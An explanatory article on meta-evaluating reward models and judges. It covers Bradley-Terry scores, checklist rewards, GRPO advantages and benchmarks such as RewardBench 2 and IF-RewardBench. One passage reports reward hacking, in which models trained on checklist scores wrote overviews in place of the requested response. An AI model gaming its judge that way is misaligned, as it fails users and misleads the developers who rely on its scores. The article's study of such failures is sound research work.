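# Testing reward models on ranking responses and detecting violated constraints

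## What reward models score, and why the order of several responses matters

A reward model scores or compares a language model's responses to guide response selection or training. Developers need one because many requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum but not whether a letter sounds friendly, and paying people to read every response that a training run produces would be too expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT, people therefore compare a limited number of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

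*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists re-ranking candidate responses, curating training data and automated evaluation as uses for the scores, alongside feedback for training. General language models can also do this work, so any model that assesses responses is called a judge model, or judge. A dedicated reward model is one trained specifically to score responses.

Many instructions contain several requirements, such as a length, a tone, and a word to avoid. A judge of responses to such instructions has to rank several responses correctly and identify which requirement a response violates.

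### Discriminative, generative and prompted judges

A discriminative reward model outputs a number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: the developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that an annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which every competitor has a hidden strength. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the annotator picks the first is

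$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the model learns mostly from pairs it orders wrongly.

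Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4.2 on its own doesn't show whether a response did what the instruction asked. The pair also records which response won but not why. If the loser had three sentences when the user wanted two, the reward model has to learn that this mattered from many other pairs, and it may instead learn something else that winners tend to share. Chen and colleagues make a related objection, that these scores compress all the evidence into one opaque number.

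Pairs can come from longer rankings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking provided every possible pair of its responses, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine.

A generative reward model writes a verdict, usually after some reasoning about the response. Another option is to prompt a general language model that has no special training as a judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known example from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The prompt contains a question and two answers, with instructions to give a short explanation, avoid favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first, and return a verdict of A, B or tie. Much of the appeal is the low price. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more in 2026, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

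The last two kinds are becoming harder to tell apart. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with a generative one that works from written criteria. The model being trained is also the judge, so it learns to write and to assess at the same time. The paper reports robust scoring from few human annotations. However, a model that misreads a requirement while writing may well misread it again while judging.

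### Constraints and the two assessment tasks

A constraint is one requirement that an instruction places on the response. A checklist contains the constraints extracted from an instruction (some papers call the items rubrics). A violation is a constraint that the response does not satisfy.

Suppose a user asks for a Paris museum recommendation in exactly two sentences (c1), without naming the Louvre (c2), and in the voice of a tired guide (c3). A model writes four responses. In the table, 1 marks a satisfied constraint and 0 a violated one.

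| Response | Text | c1 | c2 | c3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Orsay, I suppose, since my feet go there every morning whether I want them to or not. Come before ten, while I can still lift an arm to point. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Visit the Musée d'Orsay for its dazzling Impressionist rooms! You will love the view through the giant station clock. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | Try the Orangerie, which is small and has benches. Just don't make me walk through the Louvre again. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
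| D | The Louvre, like everybody else. It is big. I need to sit down. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The score in the last column is the share of constraints that the response satisfies:

$$r = \frac{\text{satisfied constraints}}{\text{all constraints}}$$

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score and separates two tasks for a judge. In constraint assessment, the judge receives the instruction, the checklist and one response, and decides whether the response satisfies each item. The score is then calculated from these decisions. In overall assessment, the judge sees the instruction and the responses but no checklist. It must find and weigh the constraints itself, then score or compare the responses as wholes. A prompted general model can do either task, but Wen and colleagues consider dedicated reward models suitable only for overall assessment.

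Checking responses against constraints is already common in training. In the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, the training judge reads the whole list of criteria, which can include dozens, and returns a yes-or-no verdict on each.

The score r weights all constraints equally, so B and C tie at 2/3, although a user who has just had a bad day at the Louvre might mind C's violation more than B's cheerfulness. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form, a weighted sum of the verdicts on each criterion. If the Louvre ban counts for half and the other two constraints for a quarter each, B gets 3/4 and C gets 1/2. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a checklist more strictly, so that a response is acceptable only if every answer is yes.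 By that rule, A passes and the other three fail. The strict rule suits a user who wants a usable answer, but it is less helpful in training, where most early attempts may fail something and it is useful to distinguish one violation from two.

### Three uses of the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N selection, which generates N responses, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, and that a similar method, rejection sampling, also trains the model on the selected responses. With correct verdicts, best-of-4 in the museum example returns A. C violates the constraint by mentioning the Louvre, but a judge could easily miss this because C mentions it only to complain. If the judge does miss it, A and C tie for the highest score, and a random tie-break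 returns C half of the time.

The order below first place doesn't affect selection, but it starts to matter in the second use, making preference pairs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the model being trained writes two responses to each instruction. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and the researchers average 25 such scores to reduce noise. For items that code can check exactly, they also include a program's result in the average. Each response's total is a weighted mean of its item scores. The researchers keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, label the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

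A pair can also consist of two flawed responses, so here the judge must rank B against D as well as A against all the others. The filter also depends on the size of the gap. If the judge wrongly scores two equal responses far apart, that pair moves into the 40%, where it does the most harm.

The third use is reinforcement learning proper, in which the model keeps writing new responses and each batch of scores changes it a little. A widespread method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used again for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. GRPO takes a group of G responses to one instruction and converts each score into an advantage, the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

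$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more probable in future, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size determines how strong the effect is. The advantages depend on the order and relative spacing of the scores across the whole group, not on their absolute level. For example, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 for the four museum responses produce exactly the same advantages as scores of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

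The true scores have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.24, so A gets an advantage of about +1.41, D gets −1.41, and B and C get zero. (This standard deviation uses the number of responses as the divisor; code that uses one less gives ±1.22 for A and D.) The table compares these advantages with the results of two faulty judges.

| Response | Correct judge | Judge that misses the Louvre in C | Judge that passes everything |
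|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +0.90 | 0 |
| D | −1.41 | −1.51 | 0 |

With one missed violation out of twelve verdicts, training reinforces C as strongly as A, so the model learns to name the Louvre as much as to avoid it. The error also affects other responses. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so raising one response's advantage lowers others. B now gets a penalty, even though all its verdicts were correct.

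The judge that passes everything gets eight of twelve verdicts right but is useless for training. All the scores are equal, so the numerators are zero, and a small constant that *F-GRPO* (2026) includes in the denominator keeps the division defined. Training then neither encourages nor discourages any response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that when most scores in a group are the same, the group's contribution to learning shrinks towards zero, however many of the responses were wrong. A lenient judge can therefore contribute nothing to learning and still have respectable plain accuracy, because most constraints in most responses are satisfied.

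A judge can also pick the best response and still misrank the others. Suppose its only mistake is overlooking the Louvre in D. The scores become 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Best-of-4 still returns A, so the judge would get full marks on a test that checks only whether it picks the best response. In training, A gets about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so D, which has two violations, is penalized no more than B or C, which have one each.

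Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem because it magnifies small differences. Lambert discusses this as a known bias of GRPO, and some variants drop the division. If a judge wrongly fails one constraint in one of four flawless responses, that response gets an advantage of −1.73, a harsher penalty than D received in the museum example for two real violations. As language models improve and their responses to an instruction become more alike, more of the spread in a group's scores may come from the judge's mistakes.

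### Why judges themselves need testing

The developer can't see any of these errors from the training run alone, because the judge's scores rise whether the model is getting better at following instructions or better at producing whatever the judge scores highly. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives a small example from early experiments, in which optimising for checklist completion led models to write high-level overviews of a response when the user wanted the response itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking, meaning that the model had found a way to score well without doing the task, and they added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addresses the request directly.

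More data does not remove a judge's systematic errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from models have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over thousands of comparisons, but if a judge regularly overlooks a forbidden word inside a complaint, every such case pushes the model the same way. The direction of the error probably matters too. The checklist paper relies on an earlier observation that false positives, which reward responses that don't deserve it, often hurt reinforcement learning more than false negatives do.

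There are also practical reasons to doubt a judge. Training calls the judge constantly, which favours smaller and cheaper models, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that moderately sized models often struggle with complex instructions and with output that has many fields. Its researchers trained their judge to reproduce the median verdicts of several frontier models before using it to score anything. That helps with reliability, but it leaves open whether the frontier models' verdicts were right. For reward models that output a number, *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites an earlier finding that they are brittle proxies for the quality of the model trained with them.

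The remedy is meta-evaluation, which means testing the judge instead of the model whose responses it judges. This requires responses whose correct verdicts or correct order have been established independently of the judge. Wen and colleagues used careful human annotation for most of their benchmark. A program can check some constraints, for example by counting sentences or searching for the word "Louvre". People have to decide whether a guide sounds tired, and they will sometimes disagree.

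## Tests that ask for the better of two responses or the best of several

The simplest way to test a judge is to give it an instruction and two responses, one of which is known to be better. The judge picks one or scores both, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better response or scores it higher. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. These tests differ mainly in where the pairs come from and how the tester knows which response is better.

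### LLMBar and the original RewardBench

Zeng and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a set of 419 human-checked response pairs, to test whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction. A hundred of the pairs are ordinary chat comparisons. In the other 319, the researchers tried to make the worse response look better. In 134 of these, the worse response answers a similar but different instruction, so it can be fluent and detailed but still miss the request. Another 92 work the same way, except that GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. GPT-4 also wrote deliberately unhelpful responses for 47 pairs, and the researchers made the last 46 by hand.

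Length can also mislead a judge. In the 134 pairs with a similar instruction, the prompt and the better response together average 287 characters, compared with 712 for the prompt and the worse response. A judge that always picked the longer response would probably get most of these pairs wrong.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presents RewardBench, a set of 2,985 human-verified pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs differ in a way that is easy to establish, such as a correct program and the same program with a bug. A discriminative reward model scores the two responses separately and gets a pair right if it scores the better one higher. RewardBench includes all 419 pairs from LLMBar, which make up 92% of its Chat Hard section, so that section is the closest thing in RewardBench to a test of instruction following.

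Scores on RewardBench have risen since its 2024 leaderboard, where the best open model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat pairs and 76.8% on Chat Hard. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% and 90.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a discriminative model of similar size. Some of the high scores may come from leaked test material. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of an earlier Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs for overlapping with RewardBench prompts.

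The subsets are also small. *BiArbiter* (2026) reports that one training stage raised its model's accuracy by 4.26 points on the pairs with GPT-4's unhelpful responses. There are only 47 such pairs, so the model got two more right.

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 language models and 15 methods of using them as judges on four human-annotated datasets, including LLMBar. The ranking of the models changed little between methods, and weaker models gained more from better methods. Results were sometimes inconsistent between datasets, so a high score on LLMBar alone is a weak reason to choose a judge.

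### Labels from GPT-4o and labels from code

Not every test relies on people for the right answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, introduced a benchmark for judges called IFBench, with 444 pairs of responses to instructions that contain constraints. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The judge has to prefer the response that follows the instruction better, and guessing again earns 50%. (Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, also from 2025, is a different benchmark and tests models that write responses.)

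Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, designed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to predict how well a reward model would work in training. The instruction-following part uses prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each answered up to 500 prompts 32 times, and IFEval's code marked every response right or wrong. The researchers discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were right, then drew 128 prompts per model, 512 in total.

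All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed just by recognising the stronger model. The model also made the errors itself. Frick and colleagues prefer such errors to planted ones, which may not resemble those a reward model encounters in training.

One set of PPE scores simulates best-of-N selection. The judge picks its favourite from a random sample of the 32 responses. The score is how often that pick is correct, calculated for every sample size from 1 to 32. If 12 of the 32 responses are correct, guessing is correct 37.5% of the time at any sample size. A perfect judge succeeds whenever the sample contains a correct response, which happens in 87% of samples of four and always when the sample is all 32. A flawed judge's results can improve and then get worse as the sample grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an incorrect response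 that the judge rates too highly.

Prompted language models can't easily compare 32 responses at once, so the researchers also drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. In the 2024 results for instruction following, InternLM2-7B-Reward did best, judging 64% of these pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 scored 58% with the better of two prompts, and a baseline that used only response length scored 52%. These models are old, but the scores suggest how much harder the task becomes when both responses come from the same model.

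### RewardBench 2: one correct response among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of four responses instead of pairs. It appeared in June 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026, and has 1,865 prompts in six domains: Factuality, Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF), Math, Safety, Focus and Ties. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not been used before, which reduces the risk that a reward model has been trained on them. In every domain except Ties, one response is correct and three are wrong. The judge scores a point only if it ranks the correct response first, so guessing earns 25%.

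Adding two more wrong responses makes a test much harder. If a judge had a 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each wrong one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct response first only 73% of the time. In practice the comparisons are not independent, because the correct response has the same score in all three. Even so, Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, though the prompts were also new.

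Each general language model was tested in two ways, and the better of its two results was reported. In one, the model is given all four responses and picks the best. In the other, it rates each response separately from 1 to 10, which often produces ties. If the correct response ties for the top rating with one other, the model gets half a point, and if it ties with all three others, the model gets a quarter. A model that rates every response 8 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

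Later papers vary the procedure. *VERA* (2026) shows the four responses in four rotated orders and averages the results, so a judge gains nothing by favouring a position. *EnGRICH* (2026) leaves out Ties and lists 5,289 comparisons for the remaining 1,763 prompts, three for each. This makes guessing less likely to succeed, since a judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would prefer the correct response to all three wrong ones only 12.5% of the time.

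The Precise IF domain has 160 items. To make each, Malik and colleagues took a user's prompt and added a constraint from Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, such as answering without the letter u. They filtered out combinations that made no sense, like a rule about variable names on a question that doesn't involve code. Five models that were strong at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the responses, and a program checked whether each response satisfied the constraint. Each item has one response that does and three that don't.

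All four responses in an item come from the same model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. Otherwise, an excellent answer that violates the constraint might be better overall than a poor answer that satisfies it. Malik and colleagues also dropped the most extreme constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them made the responses worse. They checked by hand that following the constraint had not made the correct response in each item worse.

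In one published item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. One wrong response explains the Greek origin well but puts all three of its emojis after the last sentence. A judge that checks only for the presence of emojis would accept it.

### How the Ties score works

The 102 Ties prompts have several valid answers each. Malik and colleagues' example is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven valid answers and any number of invalid ones. The score combines two conditions. Every valid answer must score higher than every invalid one, and the gap between the valid and invalid answers must be larger than the spread among the valid ones. If $v$ stands for the scores of valid answers and $u$ for those of invalid answers, the conditions are

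$$v_{\min} > u_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\min}-u_{\max} > v_{\max}-v_{\min}$$

Here are three invented judges with five answers to the rainbow question.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (valid) | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (valid) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Violet (valid) | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Brown (invalid) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pink (invalid) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
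| Gap, lowest valid to highest invalid | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Spread among valid answers | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Judge 1 meets both conditions. Judge 2 has the order right but prefers red to violet by much more than it prefers violet to brown, so it meets only the first. Judge 3 meets neither, because it puts brown above violet. A best-of-five test would give the same result for all three, since they all put red first.

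The margins matter in training. If these five answers formed a GRPO group, violet would get an advantage of +0.63 from Judge 1 and −0.17 from Judge 2. Training on Judge 2's scores would therefore make a correct answer less likely merely because it isn't red. Malik and colleagues include margins for a similar reason, since the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards less variety among them. *BiArbiter* shows that training a judge can damage this property. Its finished model scores 78.81 on Ties, down from 87.18 for the frozen base model, and the paper attributes the loss to sharper margins.

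Ties scores from different papers are often not comparable. *VERA* warns that its judges select an answer instead of scoring each one, so neither their Ties results nor any average that includes them can be compared with the published scores. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that written criteria raised the Ties score of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, from 56.86% to 82.35%. Those percentages match 58 and 84 items out of 102, which suggests that the score counts correct answers and ignores the margins.

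The overall score in *Auto-Rubric* has a similar problem. The reported 82.27% matches an average over all items, but the official rule weights the six domains equally and would give about 79.4%. Chen and colleagues list the score as 82.3% in the same table as the 84.1% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does follow the official rule. Averaging over items gives instruction following less weight, because Precise IF makes up only 9% of the items but a sixth of the official average.

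### Scores on Precise IF since 2025

In Malik and colleagues' results, most of the leading judges did worst on Precise IF. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of them overall, got 98.4% on Focus, where the wrong responses are off-topic, but 66.3% on Precise IF. Claude Opus 4 got 86.2% on Focus and 41.9% on Precise IF. So a judge can be very good at recognising relevant answers and still miss the broken constraint in most items.

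The highest later score is 81.9%, from Sun and colleagues in June 2026. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, criteria learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Without the criteria, the same model scored 67.5%. They call their results pairwise accuracy, but one reward model in the same column scores 29.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on pairs, so these are probably best-of-four scores.

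Also in June 2026, Yue, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Rubrics*) raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 45.0% to 76.1% by giving it reusable written guidance on how to judge. They developed the guidance on 100 of the 160 items and tested it on the other 60.

| Judge | Published | Precise IF | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 66.3% | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 61.9% | Malik and colleagues |
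| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 41.9% | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B with written criteria | October 2025 | 52.5% | *Auto-Rubric* |
| GPT-OSS-120B with learned criteria | June 2026 | 81.9% | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with written guidance | June 2026 | 76.1% (60 items) | Yue and colleagues |
| BiArbiter-4B | November 2026 | 44.4% | *BiArbiter* |

With so few items, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way for the 81.9% and about 11 points for the 76.1%, so the two results can't establish which method is better. The improvement *BiArbiter* claims over Claude Opus 4, 44.4% against 41.9%, is a difference of four items. The table also has no results for the strongest general models of late 2026, so it doesn't show how well the best current judges can do. An undated entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's database of AI tests lists *RewardBench 2* as not saturated.

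Scores from different formats need adjusting for guessing before they can be compared. A simple method is to calculate how far each score lies between chance and 100%. The 64% on PPE's pairs is 28% of the way, and Claude Opus 4's 41.9% on groups of four is 23%, so the two results are closer than they look. The 81.9% is 76% of the way. This method doesn't correct for the difficulty of the items.

### The case against these formats

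All of these tests score a judge on whether it picks the best response, and the order of the rest mostly doesn't affect the score. A RewardBench 2 item has four responses, which make six pairs, but the score depends only on the three pairs that include the correct response.

PPE has more responses, but its labels also leave part of their order undetermined. If 12 of 32 responses are correct, the labels determine the order of 240 pairs and leave the other 256 undetermined. A response that breaks one constraint gets the same label as a response that breaks three. Ties is closer to a ranking test because it uses all the scores, but it also has only two levels, valid and invalid.

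The gap matters for training but not for best-of-N selection. Wen and colleagues, who built IF-RewardBench to test full rankings, say the ability to rank several responses is essential for guiding alignment.

Another objection is that code can already check the constraints in Precise IF. The program that labelled the items would score 100% on them, so a developer who cared only about such constraints could use it in training instead of a reward model. The scores are therefore interesting mainly as evidence about constraints that code can't check, such as the guide's tired voice in the museum example, and it is uncertain how well they predict performance on those. A judge may be bad at spotting a forbidden letter, since language models process text in chunks of several letters, and still be good at recognising tone, or the reverse. Precise IF also adds only one constraint to each prompt, so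 it can't show whether a judge loses track of constraints when there are six.

The labels are a further weakness in some tests. People checked the pairs in LLMBar and the Precise IF items in RewardBench 2, but the labels in Peng and colleagues' IFBench came from GPT-4o. If 10% of those labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score 90%, while a judge that shared all of GPT-4o's mistakes would score 100%. The true error rate could be substantial. When Malik and colleagues built their Factuality items, they first used GPT-4o's labels and then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four responses. The two models disagreed on around 30% of the items, which the researchers discarded. Judging factual accuracy is not the same as checking constraints, so the figure for IFBench may be quite different, but the disagreement shows how much labels can depend on which model produces them.

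### The reply in favour of code

Labels from code avoid much of this trouble. They are cheap enough to produce in numbers that would be impractical with human annotators. The instruction-following part of PPE has 16,384 labelled responses. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, so a similar number of human judgments would cost at least $16,000. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same labels, and the test's makers can add prompts and responses without hiring annotators.

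Checking responses with code also gives consistent labels. Lambert and colleagues point out that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to between 60% and 70% on earlier test sets of human preferences. A judge that scores 68% on such a set might have no room to improve, whereas the same score on Precise IF means that it missed the correct response in about a third of the items.

However, the program only checks whether a response satisfies the constraint, while a judge making an overall assessment has to decide which response is better. Frick and colleagues connect the two by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. This is reasonable for a maths problem but less so for a letter of condolence that is three words over the limit. Malik and colleagues addressed this problem by dropping extreme constraints and checking the correct responses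 by hand. PPE relies on the assumption alone, so a user may have preferred some of the responses it counts as wrong.

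## Building a preference graph from constraint judgments

To test whether a judge can rank eight responses, a tester first needs to know the right order, but some pairs don't have one. In the museum example, response B loses the guide's tired voice and response C names the Louvre, and which is worse depends on the user. IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026 and presented at the ACL conference in July, therefore records only the comparisons that the constraint labels settle. For each instruction, these comparisons form a preference graph, where an arrow connects two responses if one is known to follow the instruction better. The benchmark contains 842 of these graphs.

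### Collecting the instructions

Wen and colleagues began with about 24,600 instructions. Some came from 14 public benchmarks, some came from real use, and a language model wrote the rest. The model-written instructions were based on simple requests to a chat service with more than a million daily users. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, added constraints of two to five randomly chosen types to each request, then checked that the result made sense.

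Filtering left 3,978 instructions. After a length filter, language models rated the instructions for quality and difficulty, and a clustering step picked a varied subset of those with high ratings. People then removed instructions with ambiguous or contradictory constraints, tasks that a language model can't do (such as generating an image), and questions that need highly specialised knowledge. Balancing the set by the number and category of constraints reduced it to 2,459.

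The finished benchmark has 842 instructions, and Wen and colleagues don't describe a separate step that removed the other 1,617. Many probably dropped out because their responses couldn't be ranked. If all eight responses to an instruction satisfy the same constraints, no pair has a winner.

Of the 842 instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 involve a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Public benchmarks supplied 538 of them, real use 204 and DeepSeek-R1 100. Because most of the instructions come from public benchmarks, some judges may have seen them in training, although the responses and most of the labels are new.

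### Checklists and types of constraint

Wen and colleagues adapted the checklists that some source benchmarks already had. A language model extracted the others, and annotators then corrected all of them. The guidelines describe five kinds of error: a constraint can be too vague to check, missing, invented, misstated (for example, requiring an unordered list when the user wanted an ordered one), or expired. A constraint can expire during a long conversation, such as when a user asks for French in the first message but switches to English by the third. If the system prompt requires one sentence and the user asks for two, the system prompt takes priority, so the checklist requires one.

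The average checklist has 5.38 items, compared with the single added constraint in each Precise IF prompt. Annotators also labelled every constraint using seven main categories, which divide into 54 narrower ones.

| Category | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Counts of words, lines or items | A poem of 15 lines |
| Format | Layout and structure | The whole response in JSON |
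| Content | Topics or words to include or avoid | No use of the word "happy" |
| Linguistic | Language, grammar, vocabulary, rhetorical devices | First paragraph in German, second in Chinese |
| Style | Genre, tone, emotion, point of view | Magical realism |
| Situation | A persona or scene to stay within | Churchill near the end of the war |
| Action | A task or behaviour to carry out | Refusing questions about religion |

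The museum request has a Numerical constraint (two sentences) and a Content constraint (no Louvre). The tired guide constraint belongs under Style for its tone and arguably also under Situation for its persona. Annotators could assign several categories to one constraint.

Constraints can also depend on one another. Wen and colleagues took four composition types from ComplexBench, an earlier benchmark for instruction following:

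- **Single:** one constraint, such as a request to summarise an article.
- **And:** several constraints at once, such as a summary in bullet points and under 100 words.
- **Chain:** a sequence of tasks with their own constraints, such as giving the date of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence.
- **Selection:** a condition that decides which constraints apply, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

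For the *Mona Lisa*, the last instruction requires a description in Chinese. A judge has to determine which branch applies before it can check the response, and it might wrongly accept a fluent description in English. The types can also nest, with one condition inside another.

Many of these constraints are hard to check with code. A program can easily count the words in a response, but to check that each of ten titles has at most eight words, it must first find the titles. To check that a response bolds every adjective that expresses a feeling, the program must identify those adjectives. PPE and Precise IF rely on code for their labels, so they can't include such constraints.

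### Eight responses from one model

For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. The models range from small open models to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wen and colleagues used only one model per instruction to keep writing quality and style similar across the eight responses, as Malik and colleagues did for Precise IF.

The stronger models contributed fewer of the final graphs. Four small open models wrote the responses to 327 instructions, compared with 107 for four proprietary models, including GPT-5. If every model started with a similar number of instructions, this could be another effect of dropping sets with nothing to rank, since a strong model may well satisfy the same constraints in all eight attempts.

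*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) similarly reports that, among groups of eight responses to coding tasks, the share with identical test results grew over training in every dataset. IF-RewardBench therefore tests judges mainly on responses from weaker models than those a leading developer would be training in late 2026.

### Labelling each response

Three of the public benchmarks, which supplied 218 of the final instructions, included a program to check each constraint, and Wen and colleagues used those programs. For the remaining instructions, 22 annotators who had passed an exam labelled the responses. Two of them judged each response independently, marking every checklist item as followed or not followed and giving a brief reason. Any omission counted as a violation. An inspector then reviewed all the disagreements and about a third of the other cases,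 relabelled the disputed items and settled them by discussion.

The two annotators initially agreed on 92% of the labels. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most constraints are satisfied, and two people who marked nearly everything as followed would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

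$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for the initial labels, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 76% of them. To reach that level of chance agreement, the annotators must have marked about 86% of constraints as followed. In the finished benchmark, 74.6% are marked as followed, which is consistent with many sets of fully compliant responses having dropped out.

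Annotators checked the labels again later, when they reviewed pairs of responses. This time, agreement with the final labels was 95% and kappa was 0.87. The annotators had already seen the earlier labels and the reasons for them, whereas the kappa of 0.67 measured agreement between two people working independently. Some of the increase probably comes from annotators accepting the labels they were shown.

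### From labels to arrows

Wen and colleagues could have ordered the responses by the share of constraints each satisfies. They decided against it because such an order can be ambiguous when responses violate different constraints. They use Pareto dominance instead, under which one response dominates another if it satisfies every constraint the other satisfies and at least one more. Let $j^*_{uk}$ be the final label of response $u$ on constraint $k$, with 1 for satisfied and 0 for violated. If there are $n$ constraints, response $v$ dominates response $u$ when

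$$\forall k \in \{1,\dots,n\}: \; j^*_{vk} \ge j^*_{uk} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists k \in \{1,\dots,n\}: \; j^*_{vk} > j^*_{uk}$$

The first condition means that $v$ does no worse than $u$ on any constraint, and the second means that $v$ does better on at least one. If both hold, the graph gets an arrow from $u$ to $v$, the better response.

In the museum example, the constraints are two sentences (c1), no Louvre (c2) and a tired voice (c3). The labels, in that order, are 1, 1, 1 for A; 1, 1, 0 for B; 1, 0, 1 for C; and 0, 0, 1 for D. The four responses make six pairs.

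| Pair | First does better on | Second does better on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | c3 | nothing | A beats B |
| A and C | c2 | nothing | A beats C |
| A and D | c1, c2 | nothing | A beats D |
| B and C | c2 | c3 | no arrow |
| B and D | c1, c2 | c3 | no arrow |
| C and D | c1 | nothing | C beats D |

The graph has four arrows. Any ranking that puts A first and C above D agrees with all of them, so B can come second, third or last.

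Ordering by average score would add one more arrow, because B breaks one constraint and scores 2/3, while D breaks two and scores 1/3. Many people would accept that B beats D, but somebody writing a comic audio guide might care more about the voice than about the other two constraints together, and so prefer D.

The average also depends on how finely the checklist divides the request. Suppose the annotators had split the voice constraint into three items: sounding tired, sounding bored and speaking in the first person. D satisfies all three and B satisfies none, so D would score 3/5 and B 2/5, but the four arrows would stay the same.

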